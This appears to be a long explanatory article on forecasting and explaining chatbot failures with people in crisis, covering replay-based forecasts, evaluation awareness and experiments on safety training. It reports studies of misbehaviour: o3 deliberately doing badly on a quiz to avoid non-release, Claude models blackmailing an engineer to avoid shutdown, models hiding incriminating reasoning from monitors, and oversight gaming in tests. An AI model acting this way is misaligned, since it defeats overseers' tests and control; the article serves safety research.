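Williams and colleagues compared the replays with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", test cases it takes from conversations its earlier models handled badly. If a new model fails more of these prompts than the old one did, a developer might expect it to fail more often in use.

The challenging prompts turned out to be a poor guide. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, but the challenging prompts did so in only seven, about as many as a coin toss would. Three of the six misses concerned extremist content. No model failed any of the challenging prompts on that subject, so the test predicted no change each time, although the real rate rose, fell and rose again.

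The replays had no advantage in the other 14 cases, where the real rates changed less. They predicted the direction of the change correctly in eight of them, and the challenging prompts did so in nine. All three self-harm cases are among these 14, so the result of 12 out of 13 includes no evidence about self-harm.

Forecasting how large a rate will be is harder than forecasting whether it will rise or fall. Across all categories and releases, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so a forecaster could get a high correlation just by knowing which ones are common. GPT-5.4, for example, invented facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and gave unsafe help with self-harm in about four.

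A more demanding test compares the replays with the simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replays beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that the replays would beat it, and the result does not support this (p = 0.66). The replays beat the forecast in eight of the 11 categories where rates had changed a lot, but in only three of the other nine.

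The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which GPT-5.4 did 21 times as often as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live product, not to changes in what people were asking. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed what they think was the main fault.

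In six of nine categories, the replays beat numerical forecasts based on the challenging prompts, with a p-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in those forecasts after seeing the results. Before the correction, the p-value was 0.006.

### The forecasts for self-harm

The average result also says little about crisis conversations because of how the researchers scored the forecasts. If a forecast gives a rate of p, and K of N real replies turn out to be bad, its penalty is:

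penalty = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A forecast gets a larger penalty when it gave the observed count a lower probability. This is a sound way to score forecasts of rare events, but errors about common faults affect the average score far more than errors about rare ones. The difference between the two forecasts for invented facts affected the average about 700 times as much as the difference for self-harm. A developer could therefore forecast self-harm very badly and hardly change the overall score.

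The separate results for self-harm are therefore more informative. The first column in this table gives the share of challenging prompts on self-harm that got an unsafe reply. The other two columns give the number of unsafe replies per 100,000 replies of any kind.

| Model | Challenging prompts | Forecast from replays | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.1% | None | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.2% | 6.2 | 5.5 |
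| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 5.5 | 3.7 |

On the challenging prompts, GPT-5.4 had 72% fewer failures than GPT-5.2, but in real use its failure rate was only 26% lower. Even that drop may be chance, since it is based on roughly ten bad replies from GPT-5.2 and 26 from GPT-5.4, whose sample was more than three times as large. The replays weren't reliable either. They suggested that GPT-5.2 would be much safer than GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.2's failure rate in real use was nearly four times the forecast.

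Two other categories matter for people in distress. "Mental health" covers replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and "emotional reliance" covers replies that encourage harmful dependence on the chatbot. This table compares the forecasts for GPT-5.4, again per 100,000 replies. The "no change" forecast is GPT-5.2's rate, adjusted slightly for small counts.

| Category | Replays | No change | Challenging prompts | Real rate |
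|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Mental health | 3.1 | 3.5 | None | 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | None | 32.1 |

The replays gave the worst forecast in every row. The differences between the forecasts are too small to matter much for self-harm and mental health, but the miss on emotional reliance is more serious. Replies that encouraged dependence became about two and a half times as common with GPT-5.4, and the replays did not predict the increase. That would be over 200 bad replies in the sample, too many for chance to explain.

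The method might miss dependence because it lets the new model write only one reply, and dependence tends to build up over many exchanges. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement, but they don't say whether this held for emotional reliance in particular. A difference between the replay system and the live product could also have caused the error.

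### What the rates leave out

In this study, a self-harm failure means unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide, so leaving out a crisis referral doesn't count. OpenAI could use the same replays to measure referrals by changing the grader's instructions, but these forecasts don't show how often people received no referral.

The rates also look tiny because they cover every kind of conversation. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 50 in 100,000 messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If all of GPT-5.4's unsafe replies about self-harm (3.7 in 100,000) answered such messages, about 7% of those messages would have received an unsafe reply. The true share may be well below that, since some of the replies probably went to people who had shown no such signs. The two estimates also come from different models and samples.

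When failures are this rare, a grader's occasional mistakes can also distort the measured rate. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 50,000 would add two failures per 100,000, more than half the rate measured for GPT-5.4.

The sample may be missing some of the conversations most relevant to a crisis. It covers only people who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, and it leaves out Temporary Chats, which someone ashamed of what they are writing might well prefer. It also leaves out conversations with file attachments, for technical reasons. Adam Raine's parents say that he uploaded photographs showing a medical emergency, and a replay of this kind would probably have skipped that conversation. The study also doesn't cover the Instant models, one of which was ChatGPT's default in May 2026.

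The replays do include long conversations, because the sampled message can come from any point in one. They can therefore show how a new model responds late in a conversation with an older model. Like Anthropic's prefilled tests, though, they can't show where the new model would have taken the conversation. For example, a model that slowly makes people dependent on it would be tested on conversations in which that hadn't happened.

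A model's failure rate in real use also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, the rate varied more from week to week with one model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI changing system prompts and other settings after release. People's use of ChatGPT also changes with the seasons and the news. A forecast that is accurate for the first fortnight can therefore be wrong two months later.

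### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can replay conversations that people have agreed to publish. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested this approach with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish anonymised transcripts.

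Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had five newer OpenAI models each write a new final reply. They used the failure rates in these replies to forecast the rates in production traffic, which they could check as OpenAI employees. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. Williams and colleagues ran a similar test on three of the models and found that forecasts based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time. Forecasts based on recent private conversations were more accurate, off by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for WildChat.

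The predictions were surprisingly accurate given that the conversations were two or three years old. They are good enough to distinguish a common fault from a rare one, but not to determine whether a new model is 20% safer than the last. The errors were largest for faults that arise when a model uses tools or works through long tasks, which few people asked chatbots to do in 2023.

Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning. Grading faults such as concealing uncertainty required that reasoning, and the forecasts for such faults got somewhat worse without it. But grading disallowed content, including unsafe help with self-harm, requires only the reply, so a university or regulator could run that part of the test about as well as OpenAI could.

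Rare failures are harder to study. At GPT-5.4's real rate of 3.7 per 100,000, a sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations would contain about four unsafe replies about self-harm. Another sample of the same size could easily contain two or seven, so an apparent difference between two chatbots might be due to chance. By the rule of three, a chatbot with no failures in the sample could still have a rate of 3 per 100,000.

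Researchers could learn more from the same data by first picking out the conversations that show signs of risk. Williams and colleagues similarly propose sampling more of the risky conversations when failures are very rare, then correcting for the oversampling. If WildChat users were like ChatGPT's, one message from each of the million conversations would yield about 500 messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The real number could be much lower, because people who know that researchers will publish their chats may keep such thoughts to themselves. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled had no more than two user messages, so the collection is a poor source of long conversations.

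Researchers can also use public chats to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents difficult conversations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly be measuring ordinary faults, such as complying too readily or making things up. A sample of 10,000 replies would probably contain no unsafe reply about self-harm, so a high place in this ranking is not evidence that a chatbot handles a crisis well.

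### Whether a chatbot knows it is being tested

Replays were also meant to deal with evaluation awareness, which can make a test score too high however well the testers chose their cases. The concern predates the replays. Needham and colleagues published a paper in 2025 called *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, and Williams and colleagues used its approach for the first of their three measures:

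- **Detection when asked.** A separate copy of the model reads the whole conversation and decides whether it is real or a test.
- **Stated awareness.** A monitor reads the model's private reasoning and looks for explicit statements that someone is testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.
- **Metagaming.** Another monitor looks for reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model.

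Metagaming is the broadest of the three. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI explains that the word comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model that follows an instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, even if it doesn't think it is being tested.

Williams and colleagues applied the measures to GPT-5.2 in real conversations, replays and six groups of conventional tests. The table leaves out one of the two coding tests, which gave similar results on the first two measures. Scheming means pursuing a hidden aim while seeming to cooperate, and reward hacking means earning a good score without really doing the task.

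| Conversations | Identified as a test when asked | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Coding problems (SWE-Bench) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| Mathematics exam (AIME) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
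| Private question set | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

GPT-5.2 identified almost every conventional test, but it had about as much difficulty recognising replays as real conversations. If GPT-5.4 was similar, it can't have hidden its tendency to encourage dependence because it recognised the replays, which rules out one possible explanation for the bad forecasts.

A model can recognise a test when asked, yet not think about being tested while answering. GPT-5.2 identified nearly all the mathematics exam questions as tests when asked, but its reasoning while answering them never mentioned an alignment test and seldom mentioned grading. In the tests for scheming and reward hacking, by contrast, thoughts about grading came up in most of the reasoning, and the monitor judged that they often influenced the model's behaviour.

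Thinking about a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In its March post, OpenAI examined an earlier model, o3, in a scenario where a high score on a quiz would stop the company from releasing the model. The released version metagamed, or thought about the test, in 54.5% of attempts, up from 23.5% for an early version. It misbehaved, for example by deliberately doing badly on the quiz, in 10.8% of attempts, up from 1.7%.

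### Why this doesn't show that referral scores are inflated

The conventional tests that Williams and colleagues compared did not involve anyone in distress. They read the detector's reasoning and found that it relied mainly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. A message that a crisis counsellor writes in the voice of a frightened teenager has neither. It may have other giveaways, such as a full account of the danger in the opening lines, but the figure of 98.9% to 100% doesn't measure how often a model detects them.

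For awareness to raise a crisis score by much, a model would have to notice the test often and also behave differently when it did. Let a be the share of test conversations in which it notices, r₁ its referral rate when it does and r₀ its rate when it doesn't. If its rate in real use is also r₀, the test score is too high by:

a × (r₁ − r₀)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives a referral 80% of the time in conversations it treats as real, and always when it detects signs of a test. If it detects those signs in one in ten test conversations, it scores 82%, which is only slightly misleading. To score 95%, it would have to detect them in three in four.

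Models' awareness of being tested also can't easily explain the failures that testers have found, because those happened in tests. In DistressBench, models left out steps in conversations that clinicians had invented, and Claude Opus 4.1 did much worse in Anthropic's longer scenarios than on Anthropic's single messages. Other differences between those two Anthropic tests could explain the drop even if the model never suspected it was being tested, though the longer scenarios may have seemed more real to it.

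A direct test would start with matched conversations, some from real people in crisis and some written for a benchmark, and run the three measures on both. Researchers could then edit the features that identify the benchmark conversations, without changing the danger, and see whether the model gave fewer referrals. The editing is needed because the conversations a model identifies as likely tests might also be the ones that state the danger most plainly, which could explain any extra referrals.

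### What newer models reveal about themselves

Evaluation awareness has become a larger problem with OpenAI's latest models. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. According to Transformer, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". In the card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI reports still more signs of awareness in that model. These findings also come from tests of alignment rather than crisis support.

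In a September revision to its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI distinguishes metagaming from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on its thoughts about grading in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. In a crisis test, a chatbot would be doing this if it added a helpline because it expected a grader to look for one, but wouldn't have added it for a real person. A chatbot that suspects a test but gives the same referral it would have given anyway does not distort the score.

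To tell these apart, researchers depend heavily on a model's private reasoning, which is becoming less informative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. Mowshowitz thinks the model often recognised tests without writing that it had.

The o3 results include an example of how hard it is to interpret a model's reasoning when it doesn't mention testing. In a scenario about falsifying records, an early version of the model reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.9% of attempts and misbehaved in 95.2%. The released version reasoned about them in 2.7% of attempts and misbehaved in 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the test. OpenAI said in March that it was still working on ways to distinguish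 the two.

Replays partly avoid this difficulty, because a conversation that a real person began contains fewer signs of a test. OpenAI has since used them for coding as well, replaying more than 54,000 of its employees' tasks before it released GPT-6 Astra. The emotional reliance forecast exposed a harder problem for crisis support. The replays gave GPT-5.4 few signs that it was being tested, but they still failed to predict how it would treat people who were coming to depend on it.

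## Experiments on causes inside the model

Researchers can use a replay to count a model's bad replies, but not to find what in the model causes them. To look for causes, they change one thing, such as the model's training data or the activity inside it as it writes, and compare the replies. Most of these experiments measure refusals, factual errors or failed tasks, not crisis referrals. Their results suggest possible explanations for missing referrals, some of which fit the evidence from crisis tests better than others.

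### Conflicting goals and unfamiliar cases

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. They studied jailbreaks, messages written to get around that training, but both reasons could also apply to people who have no such aim.

The first is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to be helpful and follow instructions, but also to avoid harm, and these goals can conflict. Suppose someone writes that they haven't wanted to live since a friend died, are tired of being told to call people, and just want help with the eulogy. The person's instruction favours leaving out a helpline, while safety training favours including one. A model could correctly identify the danger and still write only the eulogy.

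The second cause is mismatched generalisation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) explains that a model learns language and reasoning from a vast amount of text, but its safety training uses far less data and may teach it only the patterns in those examples. If most examples about suicide state the intent outright, the model may learn to give a referral only when the user states it. Someone might ask how to find a new home for their dog by Friday, and add that nobody will have to worry about them after that. The model may know enough about language to work out that this person could be suicidal, yet answer only the question about the dog.

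These explanations lead to different predictions. If competing objectives are the cause, the referral should return when the user drops the conflicting request. If mismatched generalisation is the cause, it should return when the user states the danger plainly, even if the request stays the same. The reasoning recorded in *SAFE-Teen* contains signs of both. Chatbots often mentioned a worrying detail without treating it as dangerous, and occasionally recognised the risk but put off a step because the teenager had refused it.

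Wei and colleagues measured whether attacks could get harmful answers from chatbots available in 2023. They did not measure whether anyone received a referral. To connect either mechanism to missing referrals, researchers would need to vary the request separately from how obvious the danger is.

### Training that changes only the opening words

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on all the text before it, including the reply so far. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) compared versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 2 from before and after safety training, and found that the training mostly changed the first few tokens of a reply.

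Safety training can produce a refusal almost entirely by changing how the reply opens. Once a reply begins with "I can't help with that", even a model without safety training will probably continue in the same way. But if something causes the reply to open differently, the training has little influence over the rest of it.

Developers can make safety training affect later parts of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard training method with one that presents the examples in stages. The researchers measured how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe replies. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression across three models averaged 3.3 on their scale with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. The models trained in stages were also better at resisting attacks on the opening of a reply.

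Both studies concern harmful replies, and a referral is a different kind of problem. A refusal usually comes at the start, but a helpline often comes after several sentences of sympathy, and "I'm so sorry you're going through this" can lead to a reply with or without one. Let s be the chance that a reply starts in the right way, and f the chance that it then does what it should. If replies that start differently never do it, the share of good replies is s × f. With invented numbers, suppose that training changes only s:

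| Task | Right opening, before and after training | Follows through | Good replies, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a harmful request | 10% → 98% | 97% | 9.7% → 95.1% |
| Give a crisis referral | 50% → 98% | 40% | 20% → 39.2% |

A chatbot that gets 98% of openings right nearly solves the first problem, but most people in the second still don't get a referral. Chatbots do much better than this when someone states the danger plainly, so their training on referrals probably affects later parts of the reply, though it may work better for some kinds of disclosure than others.

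The table resembles a DistressBench result in which models' replies were usually compassionate but often left out a step towards help. Shallow training isn't the only possible explanation, though, since the models also tended to prefer their own incomplete replies to a clinician's. Researchers could test the shallow-training explanation by measuring how much safety training changes the probability of mentioning a helpline at the point in a reply where one would normally appear.

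Shallow training also doesn't explain drift. It mainly affects the opening of a reply, and every reply in a conversation has a new opening, so a chatbot with shallow training could be just as safe in its fiftieth reply as in its first.

### Teaching an answer or the reasons for it

If safety training fails on unfamiliar cases, a developer could add training examples that resemble the cases a model got wrong. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach at Anthropic on a problem very different from crisis support. Claude models acting on their own in fictional scenarios had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such scenarios, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

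The researchers first wrote thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI did nothing wrong. This helped surprisingly little. Training on new transcripts in which the AI also discussed its values and explained its choice worked much better.

In the most efficient training data, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the AI for advice. These conversations did not resemble the test, because the AI had no decision of its own to make. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after each kind of training.

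| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good actions and reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit, which looked for many kinds of misbehaviour in situations unlike the training dilemmas. The model trained to give advice did best overall. They warn that training directly on scenarios like the test can lower measured misbehaviour without improving results on such audits. The developer would then lose a useful test without making the model much safer. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, where it almost never blackmailed anyone.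 But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

The quality of the examples had a large effect on misbehaviour. To make the advice data, Claude drafted each reply and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. In other experiments, a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

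The researchers trace the original problem to gaps in Claude's safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think that when Claude had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs, which would be a case of mismatched generalisation. In support of this explanation, Claude misbehaved less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. Adding tools to the training chats also improved its behaviour, even though it never needed to use them in those chats.

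The study didn't measure crisis referrals, and its diagnosis doesn't carry over directly, because people in crisis talk to Claude in chats, the setting Claude's earlier safety training covered best. But the study's main lesson could apply to chats too. A developer could train a model on short conversations that resemble the crisis test and get a high score, yet see little improvement with people who hint at danger or disclose it slowly. The developer could instead train the model to explain why someone in danger needs other people, then test it on kinds of disclosure that the training left out.

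Training aimed at a test can also improve behavior outside that test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. Like a developer working on a crisis test, the agents had benchmark scores to improve, but they had to improve several at once, which makes it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of a single test. Their best methods also improved results on a benchmark they hadn't trained for and in audits lasting several turns. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

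Even so, people who work on Claude don't regard the problem as solved. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was judging Anthropic's training as a whole, not reporting a result about crisis support, but can see much more of that training than outsiders can. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside models, and expects this work to become more important as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

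### A direction for the assistant's character

A model's behaviour can also change during a conversation, without further training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign of this inside three openly available models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They started from the idea that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and that developers then train it to play one of them, a helpful assistant.

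As a model processes each token, every layer of its network produces thousands of numbers, called activations. Lu and colleagues compared the activations of a model playing the assistant with those of the same model playing other characters:

1. They drew up a list of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and five prompts for each role.
2. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model picked out the answers that were in character.
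3. The researchers averaged the activations over those answers to get one list of numbers for each role. They made a similar list from the model's ordinary answers as an assistant.
4. They averaged the lists for the roles that the model had fully adopted, and subtracted the result from the assistant's list.

The outcome is a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis:

v = average activations as the assistant − average activations in other roles

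To find a reply's position on the axis, the researchers multiplied each activation by the corresponding number in v, added the products and averaged the totals over the reply's tokens. A higher value means the model's internal activity is more like the assistant's and less like the other characters'. A standard statistical method for finding the main way the roles differed produced a similar direction in all three models, so the direction doesn't seem to be an artifact of the subtraction.

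### Which conversations move the model

Lu and colleagues then had language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant's usual position when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. All three tested models did this, whichever of three other models played the user.

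The researchers also analysed 15,000 user messages to see what caused the movement. Practical questions and requests for edits kept a model near the assistant's position. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience moved it away.

A user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. If so, the length of a conversation doesn't cause this drift alone, and a change of subject could reverse it. In one example, Qwen was playing a criminal character but moved back towards the assistant after a series of ordinary requests for explanations. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts.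 A person who keeps talking about their distress would not give the model such a change of subject.

In another experiment, the first message had Qwen play a role and the second asked for something harmful. The further the role had moved the model from its assistant persona, the more often it complied, but the correlation was only 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant persona, yet the demon gave more harmful answers, so distance isn't harmful in itself.

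### Holding the model in place

To test whether the drift causes bad behaviour, Lu and colleagues prevented it. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum position τ on the axis. If h is the model's activations at some layer and v has a length of one, the method replaces h with:

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

For example, if the minimum is 10 and the current position is 6, the formula adds 4 in the direction of the assistant. If the position is already 12, the formula changes nothing. The researchers set the minimum near the assistant's typical position and applied the formula to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

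Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that told the models to play harmful characters, without lowering the models' scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. This is good evidence that position on the axis affects behaviour, because the researchers changed the activations directly and kept the prompts the same.

The evidence about crises is much thinner and comes from two example conversations. In one, Qwen encouraged a user to withdraw from other people, promised to be there forever and missed a possible allusion to suicide. In the other, Llama endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the user messages with capping, both models suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognised the suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. Lu and colleagues don't claim these were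 the best possible replies. They didn't count crisis referrals, and if a user were in immediate danger, a gentle suggestion to connect with others would fail many of DistressBench's criteria.

The three models are also smaller and older than those in the leading chatbots, and none was using step-by-step reasoning. Drift along the axis may partly reflect a change of tone, since a model writes differently when comforting someone than when correcting a spreadsheet. To show that the drift causes missed referrals, researchers would have to cap the drift in a large set of crisis conversations and count the referrals with and without the cap.

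### When the facts arrive one at a time

A chatbot might also fail late in a conversation because early on it settled on the wrong idea of what the person needed. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested this with everyday tasks, such as writing code, solving arithmetic problems and summarising documents. They split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. They ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

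Scores were 39% lower on average when the instructions arrived in pieces, mostly because the models became less consistent. The researchers ran each task ten times with each model. Scores on the better attempts fell by 16%, while the gap between better and worse attempts more than doubled. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

Another experiment with two models helps separate the effect of the earlier conversation from the effect of the information itself. The table shows average scores, out of 100, on four of the tasks.

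| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece at a time | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece at a time, then all of them again | 76.6 | 66.5 |

In the last row, the final message repeated everything the user had said, so the model had the same information in one place as in the second row. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower, evidently because the earlier exchanges had made it worse at using that information.

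Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to guess at missing details, give a full answer too soon, and then rely on that answer even when it was wrong. The models also paid too little attention to messages in the middle of the conversation. The number of messages mattered less. The researchers divided the same instructions into two to eight pieces, and two were enough to cause the problem.

The same thing could happen in a crisis. Someone asks for help with a résumé, later says that they have stopped sleeping, and later still that their family would manage without them. A chatbot that has settled on the résumé as its task might offer a little sympathy each time and return to the formatting. OpenAI's safety summaries work somewhat like the recap in the table, since they repeat earlier signs of danger to the model.

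But the study didn't involve anyone in distress, and its simulated users always revealed everything the model needed by the end. A person in crisis may never reveal that much. In *SAFE-Teen*, by contrast, the chatbots became more likely to treat a detail as a safety concern as the teenager disclosed more. No one has tested whether early assumptions cause missed referrals. A simple experiment would be to give a chatbot the same disclosure in one message and in several, and compare how often it gives a referral.

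Later studies disagree about why models get lost. Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) that models can do the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants. Their method for closing that gap significantly reduced the loss in performance across a range of models. In a crisis, this would mean that the chatbot could still help but missed that the person was no longer asking about a résumé.

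As of May 2026, even the leading models still did worse when information arrived in pieces, according to *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026). But the study shows that training can remove most of the problem. One copy of a model, the teacher, saw the whole task in a single message, while another copy saw it in pieces and learned to match the teacher's answers. After this training, small models from four families reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. Developers might be able to train for crisis referrals in the same way, with a teacher that sees the whole disclosure at once. That would work only if the teacher gave a good referral, and it would not help someone who never discloses enough.

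### Training a model to be warmer

Anthropic suggested that Claude's warmth made it more sycophantic, but its evidence was scores from only three models. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested the idea experimentally in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's side of 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing the content. They then trained Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations.

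The warm models made more errors than the originals on all four tests of factual accuracy. The increase was 8.6 percentage points for medical questions, 8.4 for common misconceptions, 5.2 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. The researchers then added a personal remark to some questions, a false belief to others, and both to the rest. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

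| What the user's message included | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 6.8 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

The researchers estimated an overall increase of 7.4 points, averaged across the four tests and adjusted for differences between models. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, and Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) announced that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". The 7.4-point average is a better guide to the usual effect. *Nature* published the study in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, which uses "can" instead of "makes".

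Further tests suggest that warmth itself raised the error rate. When the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, the change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models were about as good as the originals at mathematics and general knowledge, apart from one drop in the smallest model. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

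The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a developer who checked only refusals would have missed the change. For the same reason, the experiment provides no evidence that warmth weakens the protections against giving out dangerous information.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models were especially likely to agree with a false belief when the user was emotional. This may matter in a crisis, because people in crisis often have false beliefs about themselves, such as that nobody would miss them or that no treatment could help. A chatbot that agreed would remove a reason to seek help. However, the experiment used factual questions with known answers and didn't measure crisis referrals. A model that wrongly agrees that London is the capital of France may still disagree with a person who says they are worthless.

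To make the replies "warm", the rewriting instructions told GPT-4o to write like someone's closest and most supportive friend, reassure people and validate their feelings. Some of the models' agreement with false beliefs may come from this reassurance and validation rather than from a kind tone. The models also learned to write this way whatever the question, including when someone only wanted to know who had resigned as leader of a political party.

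*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) takes up this point in a reply to the study, arguing that the question is when warmth is appropriate and when it gets in the way. The researchers compare instructions to always be warm with instructions to vary the warmth or fit the tone to the situation. They also train new graders to recognise empathy, because they think existing ones often reward superficial signs of it.

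The distinction matters in a crisis, where a developer can't avoid the trade-off by making the chatbot cold. A person who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts may stop talking if the reply is curt, and then never receive a referral. They need a reply that takes their pain seriously without agreeing that nothing can help, and that gives them a specific person or service to contact. Training a model to do the first part better might make it more or less likely to do the second, and none of these experiments measured which.
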